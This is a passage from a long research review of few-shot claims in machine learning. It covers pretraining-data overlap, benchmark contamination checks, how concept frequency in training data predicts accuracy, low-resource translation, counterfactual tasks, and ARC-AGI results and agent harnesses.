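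Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found that users can recover much of the loss by fine-tuning on the support set, which added 7.69 points after pretraining on a different dataset but only 1.37 after pretraining on the same one. Labels on the outside data made little difference. The better label-free method treats each unlabelled picture as its own class and trains the network to match it with rotated, blurred or recoloured copies. After fine-tuning, this method gained 27.71 points over no pretraining, compared with 27.97 with labels.

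They also built a score that predicts which outside dataset will work best, and the datasets chosen with it came within a median of 1.37 points of the best one. They appear to have fitted the score to results from the same eight datasets they used to evaluate it, so it may do worse on others. Their main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the score, is that researchers should stop treating pretraining on the same dataset as the default, and should report how similar the earlier data is to the new task as well as whether the classes overlap.

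### Test items in the training data

Contamination is easiest to study in images, where near copies are recognisable. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was about 14 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet test images with near copies in its training data than on those without. Some of this gap may arise because the copied images are easier to classify, since people are more likely to repost clear photographs. The effect on overall accuracy also depends on the share of test images with copies. If 2% had them, a 14-point advantage would add 0.28 points.

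Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data with a duplicate detector and found no significant overlap with ImageNet, according to *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024). A duplicate detector can't find different photographs of the same classes, so this result is compatible with the large drops that Kravets and colleagues saw. Braccaioli and colleagues looked for shared classes by comparing class names, first by matching words and then by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Matching words would wrongly pair "crane" the bird with "crane" the machine, and the embedding check depends on the similarity threshold the researcher chooses.

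For language models, the simplest check is to search the training text for test items. Brown and colleagues looked for test items that shared a run of about 13 words with GPT-3's pretraining text. A bug had left many of these items in the training data, but scores on the items without such overlap were mostly similar to scores on the full tests. This kind of search requires access to the training text and misses paraphrases and translations. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a small model on reworded benchmark questions. It reached very high scores, and an overlap check did not detect the reworded questions.

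Membership tests don't need the training text. They check whether a model predicts a passage suspiciously well, which would suggest that it trained on that passage. But a model can also predict a passage well because the passage is predictable. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000. They therefore compare the model's loss on a passage with the lowest loss it reaches when it trains on everything except that passage:

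memorisation = (best loss without the passage − loss with it) / best loss without the passage

If the loss on a passage is 2.0 when the model is trained without it and 0.5 when trained with it, the score is 0.75. For a counting sequence, the two losses would be nearly equal and the score close to zero. In one training run, a fixed loss threshold flagged common strings before rare ones, while this score flagged the rare ones first. An outsider can't calculate the score for a commercial model, because that would require retraining it.

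Another approach is to change the test. If a model solves a published problem but fails when someone changes the names and numbers, it may have memorised the answer. But rewriting can accidentally make a problem harder, and a model that learned the solution method from the original may still pass. Newly written problems avoid the difficulty of models having learned from the original. Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,205 problems in 2024 to match GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. Several families of models did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, but the strongest models did about as well on both. Later models may train on new problems too, and there are signs that even puzzles from ARC, a benchmark built to resist memorisation, have entered training data.

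None of these checks detects ordinary familiarity with a subject, which can raise accuracy without any test item in the corpus.

### Is pretraining part of the method?

The usual defence of current practice is that the user doesn't have to label the earlier data. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* argues that having the same image in the pretraining and test data could be "a relatively realistic setup", given how much is on the internet. Six of its 12 datasets may overlap with CLIP's training data, and its method did not do noticeably better on those six.

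The defence holds for anything the user gets without extra work, which excludes validation labels because she would have to supply them. Contaminated test items don't help her, since her own photographs are probably not on the web. Class overlap helps if she is sorting photographs of common birds, but Kravets and colleagues mention emerging diseases and new kinds of AI-generated harmful content, for which no earlier data exists. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues add that when examples of the new classes are scarce, data from the whole field is often scarce too.

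### What a few-shot claim should report

A reader should be able to work out what a user would need to get the same result. Perez and colleagues proposed rules for counting labels, and the later audits add requirements for pretraining data and for chance:

- The total number of labelled examples from the new task, including any that the researchers used to choose prompts, settings or stopping points.
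- Every prompt and setting they tried, and how they chose. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) keeps its settings fixed across datasets, models and numbers of shots unless it states otherwise. Fixed settings can still hide tuning if they come from earlier work on the same benchmark.
- How many times they ran the system on the test set, which should ideally be once.
- A simple baseline that gets the same total number of labels.
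- The mean and spread over many random draws of the examples. Luo and colleagues, in their 2026 benchmark, use 600 tasks per dataset, because changing the labelled images in a 1-shot task could move accuracy from below 50% to above 80%.
- What the model trained on earlier, how closely that data resembles the new task, and how the researchers checked for test classes and test items. If the training data is secret, they should include results on items written after training ended.

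## Does performance follow what was in the pretraining data?

A model trained on a thousand photographs of finches will probably do well on a test about finches, even if the test uses different photographs. To measure this, researchers count how often each subject appears in the training data and check whether the model does better on the common ones. If they have the resources, they delete part of the data and retrain the model.

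### Images: ten times the data for each step

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts, such as "tench", "alley" and "blowing candles", from 27 test datasets. They tested ten versions of CLIP and 24 text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion. These models were trained on five public datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs.

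To count how often a concept appeared, the researchers searched the captions for its name and ran an image-tagging program on the pictures. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the name and the program found the concept in the picture. Captions often don't match their pictures. In YFCC-15M, a collection from the photo site Flickr, the caption and image had no concept in common in 36% of the pairs.

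Accuracy on a concept rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of its count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

Here b is the gain from ten times as many images. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for one type of network, ViT-B/16, trained on four of the collections.

| Images found of the concept | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
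| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

From the 1–10 column to the last one, each tenfold increase in images adds 6 to 10 points on average. Suppose a model gets 40% on a concept with 100 images and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase. It then needs 1,000 images for 50%, 10,000 for 60% and 10 million for 90%. Going from 80% to 90% takes 9 million more images, compared with 900 more to go from 40% to 50%.

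More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections, and mostly the same concepts were rare in each one. A larger web crawl would therefore mostly add pictures of things that are already common, and is unlikely to supply the missing examples of rare concepts.

The table also shows that accuracy on a rare concept depends on the rest of the training data, which the paper's title plays down. With 10 to 100 images of a concept, the network's accuracy was 17.2% after training on CC-3M and 57.1% after training on LAION-400M. The LAION concepts should be harder if anything, since a subject with fifty pictures among 400 million is rarer than one with fifty among 3 million. Most of the 40-point difference must therefore come from pictures of other things, even though the number of images of a concept predicts accuracy within one collection.

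The results for concepts that never appear are the hardest to interpret. Udandarao and colleagues stress that accuracy was much lower for these concepts, which is true for the small collections. On LAION-400M, however, it was about the same as for concepts with 1 to 10 images, and a larger network did slightly better on the zero-count concepts (60.4% against 58.9%). The networks may be able to recognise things they never trained on, but I think the main reason is that the count missed many images. The researchers set the tagging program to avoid false matches even if it missed real ones, and they left zero-count concepts out of their main graphs because the counts are noisy. One of these concepts is the red-necked grebe, and I doubt that 400 million captioned pictures include none of this bird.

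Rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. Many of the rarest were species of bird and variants of aircraft, which people confuse too. Common concepts such as "dog" often come from tests with only a few possible answers, so some of the slope may reflect which test a concept belongs to. Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend in two controls. One used a model trained on a collection of 200 million images after removing the 50 million most similar to the test images. The other used models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts. But these controls address similarity and the mix of concepts, not the difficulty of telling a Cassin's finch from other finches.

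A smaller experiment better separates the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. The researchers had Stable Diffusion generate headshots of 360 public figures and asked six people whether each image matched a reference photograph. Scores again rose with the logarithm of how often the name appeared in the captions. An obscure politician's face is presumably no harder to draw than a famous one's, so difficulty is a poor explanation for this trend.

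Models lose less accuracy on rare concepts than they used to. A large version of OpenAI's CLIP scored 45.3% on *Let It Wag!*, a test of 290 rare concepts, and 75.5% on ImageNet, a gap of 30 points. A model with more than twice as many parameters, trained on more carefully filtered data, scored 71.9% and 83.4%, a gap of under 12 points.

### Numbers and facts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether a language model is more accurate at arithmetic with numbers that are common in its training text. They could do this because both the model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and its training text, the 800-gigabyte Pile, are public. After two worked examples, GPT-J had to multiply a number below 100 by a number from 1 to 50. It was right 35.9% of the time overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the most common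 tenth of first numbers than for the least common tenth. For instance, its accuracy was over 20 points higher when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23, which is less common in the Pile.

Lack of exposure to the numbers can't have been the problem, since even the "rare" ones occurred millions of times. More examples in the prompt hardly helped, and the gap was still 73.3 points with 16 examples. The gap was 16.8 points for addition, which GPT-J could mostly do. It disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, when accuracy reached 99.6% with eight examples. The gap therefore seems to be a sign of a half-learned skill, and a current model that gets every such sum right couldn't show one.

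Razeghi and colleagues state that they make no causal claim. Common numbers are often small or round, and anyone would find 20 × 17 easier than 23 × 17.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did the same for facts. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. In a sample they read, 33% of such documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000, again a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

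They also checked whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the rarely documented questions, the opposite of the models' pattern. This rules out confusing wording in the rare questions. It doesn't show that rare facts are as easy to remember as common ones, because people could read the answers in the text.

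Larger models did better on questions about facts that were rare in the pretraining data, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on these questions. That is several million times larger than any model they tested, so the estimate mainly shows how slow the improvement was. Putting a relevant passage in the prompt helped far more.

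### Deleting the data and training again

To test whether the documents caused the correct answers, which a correlation can't show, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text. They picked 100 trivia questions at each frequency level, deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and trained a second model on the rest.

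The second model did much worse on the questions that had been well documented. There was little difference on the rarely documented ones, because the original model had mostly failed those too. The deletion was crude, since it removed about 30% of C4. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. The researchers say this made it only slightly worse in general.

Google did not deliberately include translation data when it trained PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model, yet PaLM could translate. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the model's 780 billion training tokens for passages containing two languages, then searched those passages for sentences that translate each other. They found over 30 million translated pairs across 44 languages, in 0.34% of the training passages. A separate French-English system trained on some of these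 pairs performed almost as well as one trained on the same number of pairs collected for the purpose.

They then trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without this material, replacing the removed text with other text to keep the total the same. The scores below are BLEU scores for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

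| Training data | 1 billion parameters, no examples | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, no examples | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Without translated pairs | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

Text containing translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples. Removing it from training lowered the smaller model's five-shot score by 40% and the larger model's by 10%. So accidental translations caused much of the smaller model's ability, and five examples in the prompt could not make up for losing them. The larger model evidently learned more from weaker evidence. Even after training on almost nothing but English, it scored 17.3 without examples in the prompt, though it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, and the filter had let some foreign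 text through.

Nobody retrained the full PaLM, which has more than 60 times as many parameters as the larger test model. The trend suggests that its translation quality would drop less, but two model sizes are too few to estimate how much less.

Briakou and colleagues also used the corpus to improve their prompts. In the translations they found, the French text often follows the label "Français:" rather than "French:". When they labelled the target language by its own name, PaLM's zero-shot score for translating out of English rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on a measure of character overlap. Most of the gain came from writing in the right language, which PaLM now did 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five examples, both labels scored 50.3, so a good part of the examples' benefit came from showing PaLM which language to write in.

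Larger models don't always generalise better to cases missing from their training data. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained small networks on one-digit sums but withheld every sum that combined 5 and 7. A network with about 1,500 parameters got the withheld sums right, while networks with between 5,000 and 10 million parameters got them all wrong. But training repeated the same 196 sums for 30,000 steps, which makes memorising easy for any network with enough parameters, and a web corpus rarely contains that much repetition.

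### Recall and reasoning

Facts and procedures may depend on the corpus in different ways. A model can work out a slope from a formula, but it can't work out Dante's birthplace. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared several kinds of task using Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters that trained on the Pile. They matched phrases in each question with related phrases in its answer and estimated from the corpus:

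P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count of both in the same document / count of the question phrase

If "Dante" occurs 1,000 times and "Florence" appears with it 400 times, the estimate is 0.4. The ranking of these estimates matched the ranking of the model's own probabilities best for trivia and less well for a broad test of school and university subjects. For translation, the match was not statistically significant. Larger models did better on every task, but only their trivia answers followed the corpus more closely.

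The evidence on mathematics is limited. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the school arithmetic problems, so the researchers had to score how closely the models' written working resembled a correct solution. A match with the corpus also doesn't prove rote learning. For example, Dante and Florence often appear together because Dante was born there.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went further and estimated which documents had shaped each answer. The direct way would be to delete one document, retrain and compare, once for each of millions of documents. Influence functions approximate the result without retraining:

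influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the document changes the loss, ∇f is the direction in which the answer becomes more probable, and H describes the curvature of the overall loss. For example, a model that predicts the average of its training data, 2, 4 and 9, predicts 5. Without the 9 it would predict 3, but the formula estimates 3.67. With thousands of numbers, the estimate would be almost exact.

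Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their training data. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line between two points.

For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The sample did include documents containing the result of a step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents had little influence.

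The influential documents for mathematics questions mostly showed how to do the calculation. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for every slope question included at least one that gave the slope formula or computed a slope in code. Documents that influenced one mathematics question tended to influence others of the same type, whereas factual questions mostly relied on separate sets of documents. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were about ten times as common near the top of the influence rankings as in the corpus.

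The main weakness is the sample of 5 million documents, which may have missed rare documents from which the models retrieved worked answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such elementary sums, and I agree, but they can't rule it out. Their method also treats the attention layers as fixed and ignores the later fine-tuning data. And because they chose kinds of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time, the results are weak evidence of how a model attempts problems that are hard for it.

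### Open corpora

Cohere's training data is private, so outsiders can't repeat this analysis, but they can do it with fully open models. The largest such project is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. In 2025 the institute released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a passage written by one of these models and finds exact matches in its training text within seconds. A match shows where a phrase could have come from, but common phrases match by chance, and a paraphrased source doesn't match. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a related measure. It predicts each word from the longest run of preceding text that occurs in the corpus, then compares that prediction with the model's. Wang and colleagues argue that such a measure misses links between distant words, such as a question and its answer.

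Open corpora are most useful when researchers can change them. Wen and colleagues continued OLMo3's pretraining on selected text and could keep the model copying patterns or keep it doing the sums. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics, which improved the later pretraining in several domains and at several model sizes. This fits with Ruis and colleagues' finding, since data with almost no facts could still teach something that helped with ordinary text.

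### What counts as generalising

One reply to all these studies is that they describe learning. A pupil who reads the slope formula in a textbook and applies it to two new points has generalised, even though she got the formula from a book. On this view, the models that Ruis and colleagues studied were generalising in the same way.

Razeghi and colleagues set a stricter standard. Someone who knows the procedure for multiplication should do about as well with 23 as with 24. This seems like a good test of whether the procedure is reliable, but failing it doesn't show that there is no procedure, since people who can multiply also make more mistakes on 7 × 8 than on 2 × 3.

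Memorising can even make generalising easier. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a small language model memorise 100 invented pairs of books and authors, joined by a meaningless symbol. They then fine-tuned it on one pair with an ordinary question about who wrote the book. The model could then answer that question for all 100 books, and it was right 75% of the time when they reworded it. This would usually count as one-shot learning, but it worked because the model had already memorised the other 99 answers. When they fine-tuned on 50 pairs instead, accuracy on reworded questions rose from 35% after three rounds of memorising to 98% after twenty.

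In controlled experiments with artificial languages, Ghosh and colleagues also found that models had to memorise some of the training strings to learn a language as well as possible. A model can therefore both memorise and generalise, so showing that it does one is weak evidence that it doesn't do the other.

The reply is weaker for tasks that the pretraining data doesn't explain. Ruis and colleagues found that a document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on other slope questions, but generally not on arithmetic or linear equations. The models were applying procedures to new numbers, and the documents that influenced them demonstrated the same kind of problem.

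## Can models learn something that was not in their training data?

One way to find out is to test a model on material that is almost certainly missing from its training data. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gathered a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred sentences with English translations. They put parts of this material in the prompts of several language models and asked the models to translate new sentences.

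The translations were scored with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' best scores were 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. The models did worse than the person, but they had learned something about the language from the prompt.

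### What the grammar book taught

A grammar book contains explanations of the rules and example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the two separately and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. A small conventional translation model fine-tuned on those sentences did about as well as a language model with the whole book in its prompt.

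Results for individual translations were less consistent. In one sentence, only the model given just the example sentences got "coconut leaves" mostly right, but it missed "one hundred". The model given just the explanations got "one hundred" right but missed other words. The model given the entire book did worst.

The scoring is also rough. Kalamang has a pronoun that doesn't show gender, and two of the setups translated it as "He/She", as a grammar book would. They lost points because the reference translation used only one of the two. Aycock and colleagues had no Kalamang speaker on the team, so they could not check translations into Kalamang by reading them.

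Kalamang was new to the models, but they could already translate other languages, having been trained on English and on many bilingual word lists and example sentences. The prompt therefore mostly had to supply the vocabulary and some patterns. Similarly, in Gao and Gao's experiment with "foo" and "bar", the prompt supplied new labels for a category that the model had already learned.

The test also gets weaker with age. The grammar has been free to download since 2022, so later models may have trained on it.

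### Old tasks with one rule changed

Researchers can also create a new task by changing a rule in a familiar one. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this for eleven tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9 instead of base 10, and to predict the output of code in which lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on two-digit sums in base 10 and did far worse in base 9, although someone who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten. For example, 34 + 57 in base 9 is 102. In the units column, 4 + 7 is eleven, which is one nine and 2 left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is exactly one nine, which we write as 10. To check that the models had understood the change of base, Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in the new base.

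Across the eleven tasks, the models usually beat guessing but did clearly worse than on the ordinary versions. They also did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which almost nobody uses. Both results fit the idea that the models combine some general procedure with a good deal of practice on the common case. People would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least at first, so a drop alone isn't evidence of recitation. The size of the drop is better evidence, since a careful person with a pencil could get nearly all of these sums right.

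Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps are identical. A year later they found that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did much better but was still less accurate on unlikely messages than on likely ones.

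These results are for old models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so it can probably add two-digit numbers in base 9. The best recent evidence comes from a benchmark that its developers keep replacing with harder versions.

### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape and paint it the colour of the corner cell. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the output grid with every cell correct. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

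Each task is in effect a three-shot prompt without an instruction. The rule changes from task to task, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another. The tasks rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple counting and the idea that objects hold together, and not on language or facts. Children typically have this knowledge by the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

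Models that answer directly, without a reasoning stage, have always done badly on these tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark's third version, says this was still true of the newest ones in March 2026. Other approaches did better:

- **Program search.** The winner of the first competition, in 2020, got about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one turned every example input into its output.
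- **Test-time training.** This reached 53.5% in 2024. The system takes the three pairs and makes more by rotating, flipping and recolouring them. The eight possible orientations alone turn three pairs into 24. It then fine-tunes a pretrained network on these pairs and predicts the answer. Some later teams skip the pretraining.
- **Reasoning at length.** In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 got 75.7%. OpenAI had trained the tested version on three-quarters of the public training tasks, which the rules allow.

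ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. A person needs about 30 seconds for a task from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the tasks, but this means only that at least two of the people who tried each task solved it. A typical person would score lower, which is presumably why The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes a score of 75% on the public tasks as well beyond human level.

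The foundation's yearly competition tests systems offline, on limited hardware and on tasks that nobody outside has seen. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, scored 24.03% with a 4-billion-parameter network, at $0.20 per task. The team combined test-time training with many synthetic puzzles. Commercial models had more computing power and scored somewhat higher. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having it repeatedly check and revise its answers, which increased the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

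A year later, the competition's top score was 91.25%. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with that score, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal's news article *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that three other teams also passed the 85% threshold.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses a separate set of hidden tasks. The system runs an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four graphics cards. Several agents independently write and test programs meant to turn the input grids into the output grids, and another stage inspects the results and revises the answers. Writing a program helps because the system can check it against the examples. A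 program that reproduces three complete output grids, with perhaps hundreds of cells each, is unlikely to have done so by luck, but it may still fail on the new input if it relies on something the three examples happen to share.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by acting. Its examples are the results of its own moves, as in the RL² experiments.

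To make the games new, the developers banned letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also tested each level with random play, aiming for a success rate of no more than one in 10,000 tries, although the first level of each game is deliberately easy.

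Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. This is again what "100% solvable by humans" means. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and a system takes 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%, on that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes three times as many scores 11%. A system that takes fewer actions than the human figure can score up to 115%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

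Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, for a total of 15. Suppose a system matches people on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 0.317

To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A system that needed 100 actions for a level that takes humans 10 would be stopped after 50 and score nothing for that level or any later one. The lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

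This makes low scores hard to interpret. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a verified score of 7.78%. A model could get about that by finishing every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people, or by matching people on the first level of each game (worth 1/15, or 6.7%) and then making almost no further progress. The second is closer to what happened in at least one game, where OpenAI notes that no leading model had solved any level beyond the first.

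### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch, the best model scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which followed in the spring, also scored below 1%. The table shows later scores. In the "standard" column, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the "provider adapter" column, the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

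| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These scores are from hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Unlike the small models that Gao and Gao studied, a model that reasons at length can write down a candidate rule and test it, even if no single pass through its network represents that rule.

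More reasoning also made the runs cheaper. With the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and cost $48,090. At maximum effort it scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, because it needed fewer moves.

The comparison with people has limits. Testers got a $5 bonus for each game they solved, so they had little reason to save actions, although some did restart levels to improve their count. A model can think for thousands of words before each move, while a person paid per game will often press a key to see what happens. Astra learns from fewer moves than people do, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, compared with around $20 per game for the testers.

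The cap at 115% also lets a strong level make up for a weak one, so a model can score 99.9% without matching people on every level. It still has to finish nearly all of them, because the share of levels completed limits each game's score. In March, the best models could hardly get past the first level.

### How much of this is the software?

The same Astra model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on its harness, the software around the model. OpenAI had noticed this effect in July, when keeping GPT-5.6's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first.

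The standard setup is unusually harsh because a model that works out what a key does loses that reasoning unless it copies the conclusion into its reply. A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn a new game. The foundation uses the standard score because it allows companies' models to be compared under identical conditions.

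Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and plan their moves inside it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 98.98%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%, compared with 13.33% without the harness. But these were the 25 public games, which anyone can study and which are easier than the hidden ones. For every game that scored below 80, the team also tried a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

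The foundation has good evidence that such gains may not carry over to other games. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grid and choose sensible moves, so its failures without the harness had some other cause.

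The Duke harness let the model run code to search a record of its own past moves. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who led that work, and co-authors won first place in the competition's 2026 paper track with this kind of approach. Tufa Labs had the winning entry on the competition's hidden games, with a score of 72.56%.

Frieder reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard for a similar agent. The agent tries short batches of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, ideas it has ruled out and reusable scripts. Its parameters don't change in response to the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its prompt or its files. But Frieder further trained one version on records of the agent's own runs, which probably taught it how to approach such games.

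### Are the tests still new?

ARC Prize argues that models can't memorise hidden games. This is right, with the small exception that testing a commercial model means sending the games to the company's servers. The foundation therefore keeps a second hidden set for the offline competition. But models can still practise on puzzles of the same kind, and the foundation thinks this has happened for ARC-AGI-1 and 2.

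Its best evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC grids as arrays of digits. The ARC website shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Even if it had known the ten colours and assigned them at random, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. ARC data must have been well represented in its training.

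That doesn't show that Gemini had trained on the hidden tasks, and knowing the colours wouldn't be enough to solve one. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the score. They worry more about a loop that any developer could run, in which a model invents ARC-like puzzles, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, a new hidden puzzle may be close to one the model has practised.

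The public and hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2 are similar by design, so the competition's jump from 24.03% to 91.25% partly reflects progress on a familiar kind of puzzle. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found the same problem in image tests whose new classes come from the dataset used for pretraining. The Decoder reports that models have scored lower on ARC's semi-private tasks than on its public ones, which suggests contamination.

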